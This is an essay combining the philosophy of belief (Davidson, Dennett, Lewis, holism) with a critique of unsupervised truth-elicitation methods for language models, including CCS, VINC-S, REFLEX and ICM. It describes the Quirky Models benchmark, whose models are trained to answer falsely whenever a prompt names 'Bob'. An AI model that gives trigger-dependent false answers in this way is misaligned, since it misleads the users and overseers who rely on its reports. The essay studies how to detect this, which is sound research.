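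We have to work out a person's beliefs and desires together. Suppose that carrying an umbrella has a disutility of 1 for Karl and getting wet has a disutility of 5. If p is his credence that it will rain, going without an umbrella has an expected disutility of 5p, so he should carry one if 5p is greater than 1, or p is greater than 0.2. If getting wet has a disutility of only 2, he should carry one only if p is greater than 0.5. We can therefore infer little about Karl's credence from seeing him with an umbrella until we know how much he minds getting wet.

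Lewis allows all physical facts as evidence, so the state of Karl's brain is evidence about his beliefs, and by the same reasoning a language model's activations would be evidence about the model's. But the six principles connect beliefs with evidence, action and speech, not with neurons, and Lewis held that something counts as a person's system of beliefs, desires and meanings only if it more or less conforms to them. So an inner state can't qualify as a belief merely because it has a certain physical form. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis called his earlier statement of the problem "unduly individualistic", because it would be the right one for Karl only if Karl were a unique being, and what others of his kind are like also matters.

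In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The first is to apply physics to its parts. The second is to assume that it will work as designed, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. The third, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that anything whose behavior the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense.

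In Dennett's account, the predictor starts by assuming that the agent is rational, believing everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicting itself, then lowers these expectations as experience requires. False beliefs need an explanation, usually one that involves true beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a snake on a barstool may rightly believe that he is in a bar, that the barstool is a yard away and that he seems to see a snake on it. Dennett also describes a man who phoned a biologist from a bar to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore when told they aren't. Dennett says we would need some explanation before we could accept that the man really believed rabbits are birds.

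Dennett's standard is more permissive than Davidson's. He is happy to say that a chess computer won't take a knight because it knows this would lead to losing its rook, and even that a thermostat believes the room is warm enough. Davidson considers an observer who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and might have no better way to predict one than to suppose that it wants to destroy an airplane. He says the observer might be justified but would be wrong, because the missile lacks the rich range of behavior that a thinking creature must have. The relevant beliefs and desires belong to the people who built it. So Davidson requires more than successful prediction: the behavior must also be complex enough to support a whole web of attitudes. Dennett's word "voluminously" allows for a similar requirement, though his examples suggest that he sets it much lower.

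### Three claims that go by the name of holism

Several claims have now come up, and discussions of holism often treat them as one:

- Having one belief requires having many.
- A belief's content depends on its place among the others.
- The whole collection must be largely rational.

The third claim, constitutive rationality, is that being largely rational is part of what it is to have beliefs. Davidson accepts all three claims, but none follows from another without further argument.

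Beliefs might occur only in large numbers and still not depend on one another for their content. For example, a creature might acquire hundreds of beliefs whenever it opened its eyes, each getting its content from the object that caused it. The creature could never have just one belief, but its belief about the cat would be about the cat regardless of what it believed about trees.

Beliefs could also depend on one another for their content without being rational. If the inferences a person actually draws determine what she means, bad inferences contribute as much as good ones, and a gambler's concept of luck might consist largely of fallacies. Someone might also require rationality without thinking that content depends on the web. On this view, each state gets its content separately, but the states count as beliefs only if they work together sensibly.

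Davidson argues that a belief is the belief it is partly because of what follows from it and what it rules out, so changing its logical relations would make it a different belief. He concludes that radical incoherence is impossible, and that anyone who has even one attitude has "a largely correct logic". This conclusion depends on logical relations being the ones that determine a belief's identity. If a gambler's fallacious inferences also help determine what he means, his attitudes could be much less logical than Davidson supposes.

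### Atomism, molecularism and holism

The claim about content has two alternatives. Atomism holds that a belief's content doesn't depend on its relations to other beliefs, while molecularism holds that it depends on a small, fixed set of those relations. In *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, Block gives the example of "chase", which a molecularist might define as "try to catch". Two people who disagree about nearly everything could then share the concept of chasing, as long as both have the concepts of trying and catching.

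Holists think the dependence spreads much further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Meaning Holism* (2014) traces a path from "squirrel" to "animal" to "koala" to "Australia" and suggests that similar chains link every word to every other. It also describes as holistic the view that a word's meaning consists in its distribution across a body of text, an approach usually associated with large language models.

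In their 1992 book *Holism*, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore distinguished anatomic properties from holistic ones. A property is anatomic if nothing can have it unless at least one other thing does, as with being a sibling. It is holistic if nothing can have it unless many other things do, as with being a natural number, since every natural number is followed by another. If nobody can believe that Sam is a bachelor without believing that Sam is unmarried, then beliefs of this kind are anatomic. A molecularist can accept that, because it does not show that such beliefs require hundreds of others.

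The claim that a belief needs many others could mean that everyone who believes the cat is in the oak must have certain particular beliefs, or only that they must have plenty of related beliefs, which can differ from person to person. Davidson's remark that there is no fixed list commits him to the second, weaker reading. On that reading, a botanist and a small child can both believe that the cat is in the oak, even though their other beliefs about trees hardly overlap.

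### Do the arguments for holism work?

A common argument for holism about meaning has two premises. The first is that some of the inferences people make with a word are part of its meaning, such as the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried". The second is that if some are, all are, because there is no principled way to separate them from others, such as the inference from "bachelor" to "dislikes commitment". The second premise draws on Quine's attack on the distinction between analytic statements, which are true purely because of what their words mean, and synthetic statements, whose truth also depends on how the world is.

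Fodor and Lepore drew the opposite conclusion from this argument. They thought that once any inferences count as part of meaning, it is very hard to avoid counting all of them. They found that result so implausible that they thought it better to count none, which left them with atomism. Fodor was willing to accept that there could be a "punctate" mind, one with exactly one belief.

Block agrees that the argument fails but thinks it goes wrong at the second premise. No principled number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. Similarly, there might be no sharp boundary between the inferences that matter to meaning and those that don't, even though most inferences clearly don't. Block adds that the attack on analyticity also threatens holists, because if an inference can be part of meaning only by being analytic, and nothing is analytic, then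 no inferences are part of meaning.

Atomism has its own difficulties. Atomists usually say that "cat" gets its meaning from some causal connection with cats. But foxes seen at dusk can also cause people to say "cat", and atomists have to explain why this is a mistake rather than a sign that "cat" means "cat or fox at dusk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no explanation so far has been convincing. Words such as "unless" and "quickly" are even harder for atomists to account for, since nobody learns them by having an example pointed out.

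These objections don't refute Davidson, because he argues from how attitudes explain behavior, not from the claim that if some inferences matter, all must. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* challenges him more directly. It questions how much radical interpretation can establish, since Davidson infers principles about the nature of belief from what an interpreter must assume to succeed. Davidson defends this inference by arguing that language exists for communication, so others must be able to discover whatever a speaker means. Ludwig thinks this shows less than Davidson needs, because communication may require only that people with similar beliefs in similar surroundings can understand one another, not that any speaker could interpret any other from scratch. Actual interpreters also know a good deal about human psychology, which Davidson's interpreter isn't allowed to use.

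This objection weakens the case for correspondence more than the case for coherence. If real interpreters can rely on what they know about people, they don't have to assume in advance that every possible speaker is mostly right about the world. Ludwig thinks the requirement of coherence survives because it comes from reflecting on what an agent is, not from the interpreter's situation. That reflection tells us about the ordinary concept of an agent, so it will be less convincing to someone who thinks the science of the mind may revise that concept, as it has revised others.

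In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore challenge a broader "Interpretivist consensus" that Dennett had sketched in 1987. As they describe it, the consensus holds that strictly speaking there are no beliefs, although talk of beliefs is too useful to give up. Interpretivists don't have to deny that there are beliefs. Davidson resisted the suggestion that there is no fact of the matter about what people believe, and in *True Believers* Dennett himself called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though one that only somebody using the intentional stance can discern.

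### If everything depends on everything, can anyone change their mind?

Strict holists hold that the content of each belief depends on all of a person's other beliefs. Block considers someone who first accepts and later rejects the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon." Rejecting it changes which inferences she makes with it and so, for the strict holist, changes what it means. It follows that she now rejects something different from what she used to accept, and hasn't changed her mind. For the same reason, two people who differ in a single belief never quite disagree, because they never mean the same thing. Fodor and Lepore argue that this would also be a problem for psychology, since a law such as "the belief that one is in danger releases adrenaline" requires that different people can share that belief.

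Many holists reply that people don't need identical beliefs to understand each other, only similar ones. But similarity is hard to define. Two people's concepts of a cat seem similar because both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets. But they share these beliefs only if they mean the same by "mammal" and "pet", which the strict holist denies. One solution is to give each belief two kinds of content, one that depends on the web and one that depends only on which things in the world the belief is about. Two people's webs are then similar if they contain many beliefs about the same things.

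Lewis relaxes the definition. Block illustrates this by supposing that three inferences, A, B and C, are closely tied to the meaning of "if". A person counts as having the concept if she accepts at least two of them. Someone who accepts only A and B can then disagree about C with someone who accepts all three, and both are still talking about "if". But the looser definition makes it more likely that some unintended concept will also satisfy it.

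The objection also assumes that any change in what determines a content must change that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this doesn't follow from interdependence. The result of an election depends on every vote, yet one voter can change sides without changing who wins. Likewise, the best overall interpretation of a person could depend on everything she thinks and does and still assign the same content to "the cat is in the oak" after she changes her mind about Bernini. This seems the most natural position for an interpretivist. It gives up the idea that contents are as fine-grained as the webs that determine them, which some holists want for psychology, but it keeps all three of Davidson's claims.

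### Believers who contradict themselves

A more obvious problem for constitutive rationality is that people are often irrational, yet we still understand them. The logician Gottlob Frege, for example, built arithmetic on axioms that turned out to be inconsistent, and nobody concluded that he had no beliefs about arithmetic.

Some psychologists have gone further and argued that irrationality is the norm. In one well-known experiment, the selection task, people see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked to flip as few cards as possible to check the rule that every vowel has an odd number behind it. Many choose E and 5, but the right cards are E and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule.

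Ludwig gives two replies. First, the mistake may be smaller than it looks. When a card shark says that a card with a certain mark is an ace, we usually take him to mean that all the aces have the mark as well. Someone who reads the rule this way has a good reason to turn over the 5, though not to leave the 4 alone. Second, and more importantly, the experimenters could only identify a mistake by assuming that their subjects understood the instructions, believed that the cards had two sides and were trying to get the answer right. If a subject had no coherent attitudes, touching the wrong cards wouldn't be an error in reasoning.

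Describing belief as all or nothing can also make a person seem inconsistent. Block notes that a person can be confident of each of many statements and still doubt that all of them are true. If she gives each of 100 independent statements a credence of 0.99, her credence that they are all true should be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. These credences are coherent, but if we describe them only as belief and disbelief, she contradicts herself by accepting every statement and rejecting their conjunction.

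Other critics, including the philosophers Christopher Cherniak and Stephen Stich, have tried to imagine believers whose reasoning is alien to ours, not just worse. These believers find our hard inferences easy and our easy ones hard. Ludwig answers that they are not a counterexample, because nothing in the story makes their beliefs massively incoherent. He also doubts that the story makes sense. If someone can't see that "it is raining and cold" implies "it is raining", it is hard to say why we should credit her with the concept of "and", let alone with complicated inferences that use it.

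Where these replies succeed, it is because they treat inconsistency as local and as a matter of degree. Davidson describes irrationality as a "perturbation of reason", a disturbance in an otherwise rational pattern. Lewis asks only that a person's attitudes conform to his principles "more or less", and Dennett treats perfect rationality as a starting assumption that can be revised. Ludwig suggests imagining someone whose attitudes become more incoherent step by step. The person starts with a few odd opinions, and by the end we have no reason to speak of opinions at all, but no single step marks the change.

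This makes constitutive rationality more plausible but much harder to test. None of the three philosophers says how much incoherence is too much, so almost any amount that an experiment finds could count as a perturbation. The thesis also implies nothing definite about any single pair of statements. For example, a person might believe that her brother is honest but, when the subject is money, believe that he isn't. An interpretivist can attribute both beliefs to her as long as enough of her other beliefs about honesty, money and her brother make sense.

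## How much of that web do consistency-based methods assume?

Constitutive rationality implies nothing definite about any single pair of statements, but contrast-consistent search (CCS) examines only single pairs. The CCS loss compares the probability of "Cats are mammals" with that of "Cats are not mammals", does the same for bats and birds, and averages the results. It never compares the statements about cats with those about bats. Training a probe on 1,000 questions therefore imposes 1,000 separate requirements, each on two texts. The probe uses the same direction θ for every question, but this doesn't make its answer to one question support its answer to another.

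If a score counted as a credence only when the negation had a matching score, credences would be anatomic, meaning that nothing could be a credence unless at least one other thing was too. This requirement is much weaker than holism. A molecularist, who ties content to a small, fixed set of relations, could accept it as part of what it takes to understand "not".

Even calling the requirement "anatomic" may be too strong. On one common view, disbelieving that cats are mammals is the same as believing that they aren't, so the two scores measure one attitude twice. Fodor's punctate mind, which has exactly one belief, could then meet the requirement. After training, the probe can also score any single text without its negation.

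### What three statements can show

Suppose a probe gives a probability of 0.9 to "The restaurant is open", 0.9 to "The restaurant has a free table" and 0.3 to "The restaurant is open and has a free table". It gives their negations 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The probabilities of each statement and its negation sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero.

These numbers still break the probability axioms. "A and B" is false only if A is false or B is false. Each of those has a probability of 0.1, so the probability that at least one of them happens is at most 0.2. Therefore

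P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1 = 0.8

Someone who bet according to the probe's numbers would be certain to lose money. They would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is true, pay 90 cents for a similar ticket on B, and sell a ticket on "A and B" for 30 cents, spending a net $1.50. If both statements are true, they collect $2 but owe $1 on the ticket they sold. If only one is true, they collect $1, and if neither is, they collect nothing. They get back at most $1, so they lose at least 50 cents.

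The confidence loss doesn't help. If a probe assigns 0.9 to both A and B, a coherent probability for their conjunction lies between 0.8 and 0.9. The confidence loss for the conjunction and its negation is 0.04 at 0.8 and 0.01 at 0.9, but it is zero if the probe is certain that the conjunction is false, so this incoherent answer has a lower loss than any coherent one.

The CCS loss allows many logically impossible combinations of answers. It approaches zero whenever the probe confidently marks one member of each pair true and the other false. With three pairs, one each for A, B and "A and B", there are 2³ = 8 ways to do this. Only four are logically possible, because the truth values of A and B settle that of "A and B". Ten statements and their 45 two-way conjunctions make 55 pairs, so about 36 quadrillion patterns have a loss of essentially zero, and only 1,024 of them are logically possible.

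A linear probe on real activations may be unable to produce most of those patterns, and experiments would have to show whether trained probes handle conjunctions. If a CCS probe's scores for conjunctions turned out to be coherent, the loss could not explain it. The objection that training created the consistency would apply only to the scores for pairs of a statement and its negation.

### Telling truth from falsity

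Negation consistency does not even determine which answers the probe marks as true. CCS gives a probe for falsehood the same loss as a probe for truth. With the original loss function, the two losses are exactly equal only if each pair of probabilities sums to one, but Farquhar and colleagues' correction makes them equal for every pair.

Burns and colleagues showed how to determine, in principle and without labels, which of a probe's two groups contains the true statements. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "Bats are birds" in the other. One must be true and the other false, though the researcher need not know which. The conjunction "Cats are mammals and bats are birds" must therefore be false, so whichever group it falls into is the false group. The disjunction "Cats are mammals or bats are birds" must be true, which gives a second check. The method depends on the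 model being able to evaluate conjunctions and disjunctions.

The repair needs one statement of each kind. The table lists the four possible patterns of truth values for A, B and "A and B", and the result of swapping true and false in each.

| A, B, "A and B" | After the swap | Still possible? |
|---|---|---|
| true, true, true | false, false, false | yes |
| true, false, false | false, true, true | no |
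| false, true, false | true, false, true | no |
| false, false, false | true, true, true | yes |

Two statements with the same truth value reveal nothing, because the swapped pattern is also possible. A mixed pair gives the swap away.

The last column of the table relies on "and" having its usual meaning. After true and false are swapped, a conjunction comes out true unless both of its parts are false, which is how "or" behaves. Someone who also swapped the meanings of "and" and "or" would therefore find the swapped answers consistent. "Not" behaves the same way whichever value we call true, so any number of negations leaves the original and swapped answers tied. One suitable conjunction can break the tie, provided that the researcher knows which word means "and".

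### Is confidence a requirement of logic?

A person can fully accept the law of excluded middle and still give 0.5 each to "The coin landed heads" and "The coin did not land heads", because they can be certain that one of the two is true without knowing which. The confidence loss in CCS penalizes these probabilities. To derive the loss from the law, we would have to add that a rational person always knows which of the two statements is true. If the loss did express the law, as Burns and colleagues say, CCS would assume two laws of logic instead of one.

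The corrected confidence loss is even further from any law. It is zero whenever either probability is 0 or 1, so it would not penalize a probe that gave a probability of 1 to both a statement and its negation, or 1 to the statement and 0.5 to the negation.

The confidence loss may instead matter only because it stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, the other reason Burns and colleagues gave for including it. Schouten and Bloem tested this on five datasets where CCS works well. They dropped the confidence loss and blocked this solution in two other ways, by fixing the length of θ so that it could not shrink to zero and by removing directions along which the training activations do not vary. The probes still averaged only 58% to 74%, depending on the dataset, about as poor as with the consistency loss and neither precaution. Probes trained on the confidence loss alone averaged 81%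 to 100%, compared with 87% to 100% for the full method.

They checked their explanation, that the confidence loss favors directions with a lot of variation, on a set of movie reviews. The directions they found with this loss alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component (1 would mean they pointed the same way), while those they found with the consistency loss alone had almost nothing in common with the first few components.

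So the part of CCS that contributed more to accuracy in these tests assumes that truth is salient, meaning that it accounts for much of the variation in the activations. This is an assumption about how models represent things, and it is logically independent of how rational they are.

### Adding paraphrases

One way to assume more of the web is to link each statement to more than its negation. In spring 2023, researchers at EleutherAI and elsewhere extended the principal-component method that Burns and colleagues had tried alongside CCS. Their version, VINC-S, adds paraphrase invariance, the requirement that statements with nearly the same meaning get nearly the same score. For example, "Cats are mammals" should score about the same as "Every cat is a mammal".

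VINC-S looks for the direction w of length one that maximizes

wᵀ(αA₁ + βA₂ + γA₃ + σA₄)w

Each matrix A rewards a different property, and the researcher chooses the weights α, β, γ and σ. The α term rewards variation along w, the β term rewards agreement among paraphrases, and the γ term rewards opposition between statements and their negations. The σ term uses any available labels to reward a large distance between the average true statement and the average false one. As with Schouten and Bloem's method, the solution is an eigenvector, here the one with the highest eigenvalue. The team used labeled examples to decide which end of it meant "true".

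With ten wordings of each statement and ten of its negation, each text is linked to nineteen others, but all twenty concern the same proposition. Statements about cats are still not linked to statements about bats. The new requirement also isn't purely logical, because it applies only to someone who understands both wordings. A person who doesn't know that a fortnight is two weeks can reasonably give different credences to "The sale lasts a fortnight" and "The sale lasts two weeks".

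The team tested VINC-S on the Quirky Models benchmark, which has 12 tasks and a model for each. The models make systematic errors when the prompt mentions "Bob" and answer truthfully when it mentions "Alice". The team trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder ones with Bob. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

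Averaged over all layers, the best settings scored 0.648. All of them included the variation term and left out negation consistency. An equal mix of those two terms scored 0.611, and labels alone scored 0.63. The team concluded that all the effects were small, that the negation term was harmful across layers, and that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". They described the project's empirical side as largely unsuccessful.

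This doesn't show that the relation between a statement and its negation is useless. Even when negation and paraphrase had no weight in the search for a direction, they affected every answer, because the team scored each question by taking the difference between the two members of a pair and averaging over paraphrases. The team noticed that scoring this way had a large effect. The benchmark was also a poor fit in one respect, because the probes used activations at the answer token, and the training that gave the models their quirks had not covered that token.

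### Repairing a graph of answers

Researchers who worked with a model's answers instead of its activations added links between different propositions. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called REFLEX. It adopts a simple definition of belief, under which a model believes a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true.

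Given a multiple-choice question, REFLEX turns each option into a statement and has the model generate premises that would imply it. It then generates premises for those premises, and so on to a fixed depth, and adds the negation of each statement. It asks the model whether each statement is true and whether each set of premises implies its conclusion, and records how confident the model is. The resulting graph has more than 350 nodes on average.

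One question was what happens when someone heats ice. The model at first rejected the right answer, that it will leave a puddle. But it accepted that heating ice will melt it, that melting will result in a puddle, and that these two premises imply the puddle answer. A standard constraint solver then looked for the way to remove such conflicts with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty for reversing an answer or breaking a rule rises with the model's confidence in it. Suppose the model's confidence was 0.6 in rejecting the puddle, 0.9 in each premise and 0.8 in the implication. Reversing the puddle answer carries a penalty of 0.6, less than any other repair, so the solver reverses it. In the actual case, too, accepting the puddle was the repair with the lowest penalty.

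On three datasets, REFLEX raised the consistency of the answers by 8 to 11 percentage points without lowering overall accuracy. REFLEX takes most of its implications from the model, whereas an earlier system needed hand-written rules.

This method comes closer to the holist's picture than CCS does. It links different propositions through implications that the model itself accepts, including any bad ones, much as a gambler's fallacies might help determine what he means by "luck". But the graph covers only propositions related to one question, and the researchers supply the rules about negations and competing options. The method doesn't change the model, so the repaired graph's consistency is a property of the model and the solver together.

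REFLEX does have an advantage over a search that selects for consistency, because the model's contradictions are visible before the repair. In another example, the model answered that giraffes give live birth and that spiders do too, and was more confident about the spiders. In the earlier police comparison, Kassner and colleagues would have all twenty witness statements on file, not just the five that agree. Only the unrepaired graph could count as evidence for or against a web of consistent beliefs.

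### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), a method that relates every answer in a dataset to every other. ICM starts with unlabeled claims, such as proposed solutions to math problems, and searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together. The researcher can then train the model further on those labels (fine-tuning) or put them in a prompt as examples.

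The score for a set of labels D has two parts:

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − (number of inconsistencies)

The sum measures what Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability. For each claim xᵢ, they show the model all the other labeled examples and record the probability it gives to the label yᵢ. If the labels mark correct solutions, a capable model can infer the pattern from the other examples and predict the label confidently. If the labels are random, it can't do much better than 0.5. The score therefore favors labels that track a single concept the model already has.

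Mutual predictability alone has a useless solution, which is to label every claim "true" so that each label is easy to guess from the others. The count of inconsistencies is meant to rule this out. The logical rules are simple and apply to two claims at a time. Two different answers to the same math problem can't both be correct, and response A can't be better than response B if B is better than A.

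Finding the best labels exactly would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and fix any contradictions among them.
2. Pick another example, usually one that has a logical connection with those already labeled.
3. Give it the label that the model considers most likely in light of the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for the two and keep the one with the best score.
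5. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by an amount d, keep it anyway with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

The last step prevents the search from settling too early. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has about a 61% chance of being kept at the start and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps.

The fourth step is necessary because the published formula gives the rules little weight. Wen and colleagues usually set α to 50, so raising the probability of one label from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 50 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 29 points, while breaking a rule subtracts one or two. They found that maximizing the score still left many contradictions, so they added the repair step to remove them.

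The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning Llama 3.1 models on different labels, with CCS probes for comparison. The given labels come from the benchmarks, except for Alpaca, where they are human annotators' judgments.

| Task | Given labels | ICM labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
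| More helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

CCS came last even though Wen and colleagues used its best layer and the better of its two readings. The comparison is a little uneven, since fine-tuning changes the model, whereas a probe only reads from it. The model also learned more from ICM's labels than from equally accurate labels made by adding random errors to the correct ones. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet, and on average it did about as well as one trained with human labels.

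ICM imposes more relations than any of the other methods, but a holist would not recognize most of them. For Davidson, a belief about a cat in an oak depends on beliefs about cats and trees. In ICM, the label on a solution about pencils helps to predict the label on an unrelated solution about train fares because both labels express correctness, but neither claim is a reason to accept the other. In the blog-author task, the label marks which of two posts a man wrote, and two such labels can predict each other without any beliefs supporting one another. ICM's logical relations connect answers to the same question, as in CCS. Judged by logical relations, REFLEX assumes more of the web than ICM does.

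Like CCS, ICM assumes that the target concept is salient to the model. In one test, Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. This preference is perfectly consistent but unrelated to what the model had learned about good poems, and ICM did no better than chance.

### How much do the logical rules contribute?

When Wen and colleagues ran ICM without its logical rules, the results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse. On Alpaca the rules were crucial, because without them the search almost always gave every claim the same label. Removing the rules often left the best result intact but made bad results more common, so they credited most of ICM's success to mutual predictability. They suggested that mutual predictability may also enforce subtler kinds of consistency that simple rules cannot capture.

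Later work explained ICM's performance differently. In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to match ICM with simpler methods in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. The main one was bootstrapping, in which the researcher has the model label some claims with no examples in the prompt, uses those labeled claims as examples in a new prompt for labeling more, and repeats. This involves no search or score. They also enforced consistency directly. For Alpaca, they marked "A is better" or "B is better" as true, whichever the model scored higher, and the other as false. For math problems, if the highest-scoring solution scored high enough, they marked it and any others with the same numerical answer as true. They marked all remaining solutions as false.

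They measured success as the share a method recovered of the gap between the model's initial accuracy and its accuracy with correct labels. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 78% would recover 90% of the gap. Bootstrapping with enforced consistency recovered 83% to 100% when they used the resulting labels in prompts, and 91% to 99% when they fine-tuned on them. Even examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% in prompts, probably because they show the model what kind of task it is doing.

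Shrivastava and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping and logical consistency were the most useful parts of ICM. On Alpaca and the math problems, fine-tuning on the model's initial answers worked almost as well as training on correct labels once they had made those answers consistent. In a comment on *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, the blog post that announced ICM, a researcher mentoring follow-up work said they had also come to doubt that mutual predictability was responsible for ICM's performance.

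A model that tends to answer "true" may call both "A is better" and "B is better" true. The logical rule helps modestly by forcing a choice between them, based on which claim the model scored higher, which the separate answers do not show. CCS combines the two scores for a pair in much the same way. The rule applies within one question and does not require the model's answers to different questions to be consistent with each other.

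According to Shrivastava and colleagues, Wen and colleagues' implementation for TruthfulQA required answers that were actually both true or both false to get the same label. One question was about the biggest European city that does not host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, so the model had to accept all four or reject all four. A model that correctly rejected London would also reject Saint Petersburg, even if it would otherwise have accepted it, so the rule leaked information about the answers. The rule also permitted a contradiction, because the model could accept all four cities when at most one can be the biggest. ICM's results on this dataset are therefore weak evidence about what consistency constraints can achieve.

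The comparison with bootstrapping has limits. Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46%, so they compared their methods with Wen and colleagues' reported figures, which came from a slightly worse prompt. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels improved accuracy by about ten points, while the simple methods improved much less or collapsed. But bootstrapping is much faster, taking about 40 minutes to label 1,000 examples, while ICM took hours to label 256. Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping for these reasons, and they mention but did not try more sophisticated consistency requirements.

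Mutual predictability may still matter even when no one measures it, because each round of bootstrapping chooses labels in light of earlier ones and so tends to make them predictable from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this point. It treats ICM, bootstrapping and debate between models as ways of maximizing coherence, which it defines as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviors according to the model before the new training. A more likely set of answers can be specified with a shorter description, so the most coherent answers are also the simplest according to that model.

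"Coherence" in this sense differs from the coherence that interpretivists require. A model that had learned a popular superstition might assign a very high probability to a superstitious set of answers. A set of answers could also be likely as a whole even if it included a contradiction that people often make.

### The holist's reply

A holist could object that, although researchers may write only a few relations into a loss or a rule, they must first decide which texts deny one another, and this requires knowing what whole sentences mean. "No" denies "Yes" only as an answer to the same question. Schouten and Bloem describe a contrast pair as two pieces of language that, if someone uttered them, would assert and deny the same proposition. For Davidson, only a speaker with many beliefs and intentions can assert anything. A researcher who builds contrast pairs already knows which word means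 "not", whereas Davidson's interpreter has to discover this by working out much of what the speaker thinks.

Suppose an interpreter knew which word meant "not", but didn't know which of two other words meant "and" or which of the probe's groups was the true one. Every statement built from "and", "or" and "not" would fit two readings equally well, the right one and one that swaps "and" with "or" and truth with falsity. More logical relations of this kind would not show which reading was right. The interpreter would need other evidence, such as what was going on when a speaker accepted a sentence.

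The objection is right that the researcher relies on what the sentences mean, but it doesn't show that the method assumes a web of beliefs in the model. A teacher who writes a true-or-false quiz also relies on what the sentences mean, but doesn't assume that the pupils will understand them, and pupils may even get good marks without doing so.

The assumption comes in when someone describes a probe's output as the model's credence that cats are mammals. This description implies that the model understands "Cats are mammals" as English speakers do, which no requirement relating the sentence to its negation can establish. A pupil who thought that "mammal" meant "pet" would still mark "Cats are mammals" true and "Cats are not mammals" false. To find out what he believed, the teacher would have to ask him about other animals, such as whales, which are mammals but not pets.

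## Does the consistency requirement decide what the probe finds?

The consistency requirement in contrast-consistent search (CCS) would determine what the search finds if truth were the only feature that gave a statement and its negation opposite scores. If many features do this, something else must determine which one the search finds, and the method's success may have little to do with any assumption about rational belief.

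### Every yes-or-no feature has a perfect probe

The CCS loss does not favor truth over any other yes-or-no feature of the questions, as Farquhar and colleagues proved. Call the feature h, and let h(q) be 1 or 0 for each question q. It could be whether the right answer is "yes", but it could equally be whether the question has more than ten words. According to their first theorem, some probe has the lowest possible loss and answers "yes" exactly when h(q) is 1. The proof constructs it:

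1. For every question, let the probe give the "Yes" text the probability h(q) and the "No" text the probability 1 − h(q).
2. The consistency loss compares the first probability with one minus the second. Both are h(q), so this loss is zero.
3. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller probability. One of h(q) and 1 − h(q) is always zero, so this loss is zero too.
4. Both losses are squares and can't be negative, so no probe can do better.
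5. The final score for "yes" is ½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))], which equals h(q).

A set of 1,000 questions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such features. Each has a perfect probe, and only one of them gets every question right.

The second theorem covers imperfect probes. Its construction starts with any probe and any list of answers. Wherever the two disagree, it replaces both of the probe's probabilities with one minus their value. For example, 0.9 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" become 0.1 and 0.8. The score for "yes" drops from 0.85 to 0.15, so the answer changes, but the consistency loss stays at 0.01. The confidence loss also stays the same in the corrected version, which treats probabilities near one like those near zero. This construction can change the answer to a single question, whereas reversing the whole direction, as described earlier, changes every answer.

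Both theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe uses one direction and one constant for every question, so it may be unable to produce most lists of answers. Its outputs also never reach 0 or 1, so its loss can approach zero but not reach it. Even if a linear probe could detect long questions, training might not find that probe. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that whether CCS finds truth depends on inductive biases, meaning whatever makes training favor one solution over another. These could come from the prompt, the model or the training procedure, and none of them gives a principled reason to expect truth.

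Requiring a probe to be linear restricts it little when the training set has fewer pairs than an activation has numbers. Unless the activations are unusually redundant, a linear probe can then fit any feature that is "yes" for half of the questions, even one assigned by coin toss. But a probe fitted to coin tosses would do no better than chance on new questions. A wrong feature is a serious rival to truth only if the model represents it in a way that generalizes to new text, and researchers need experiments to find out whether any such features exist.

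### Bananas and sheds

Farquhar and colleagues started with a feature that is clearly not knowledge. They used movie reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. For each review, they made a pair of texts, one saying the review was positive and the other saying it was negative. They added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half.

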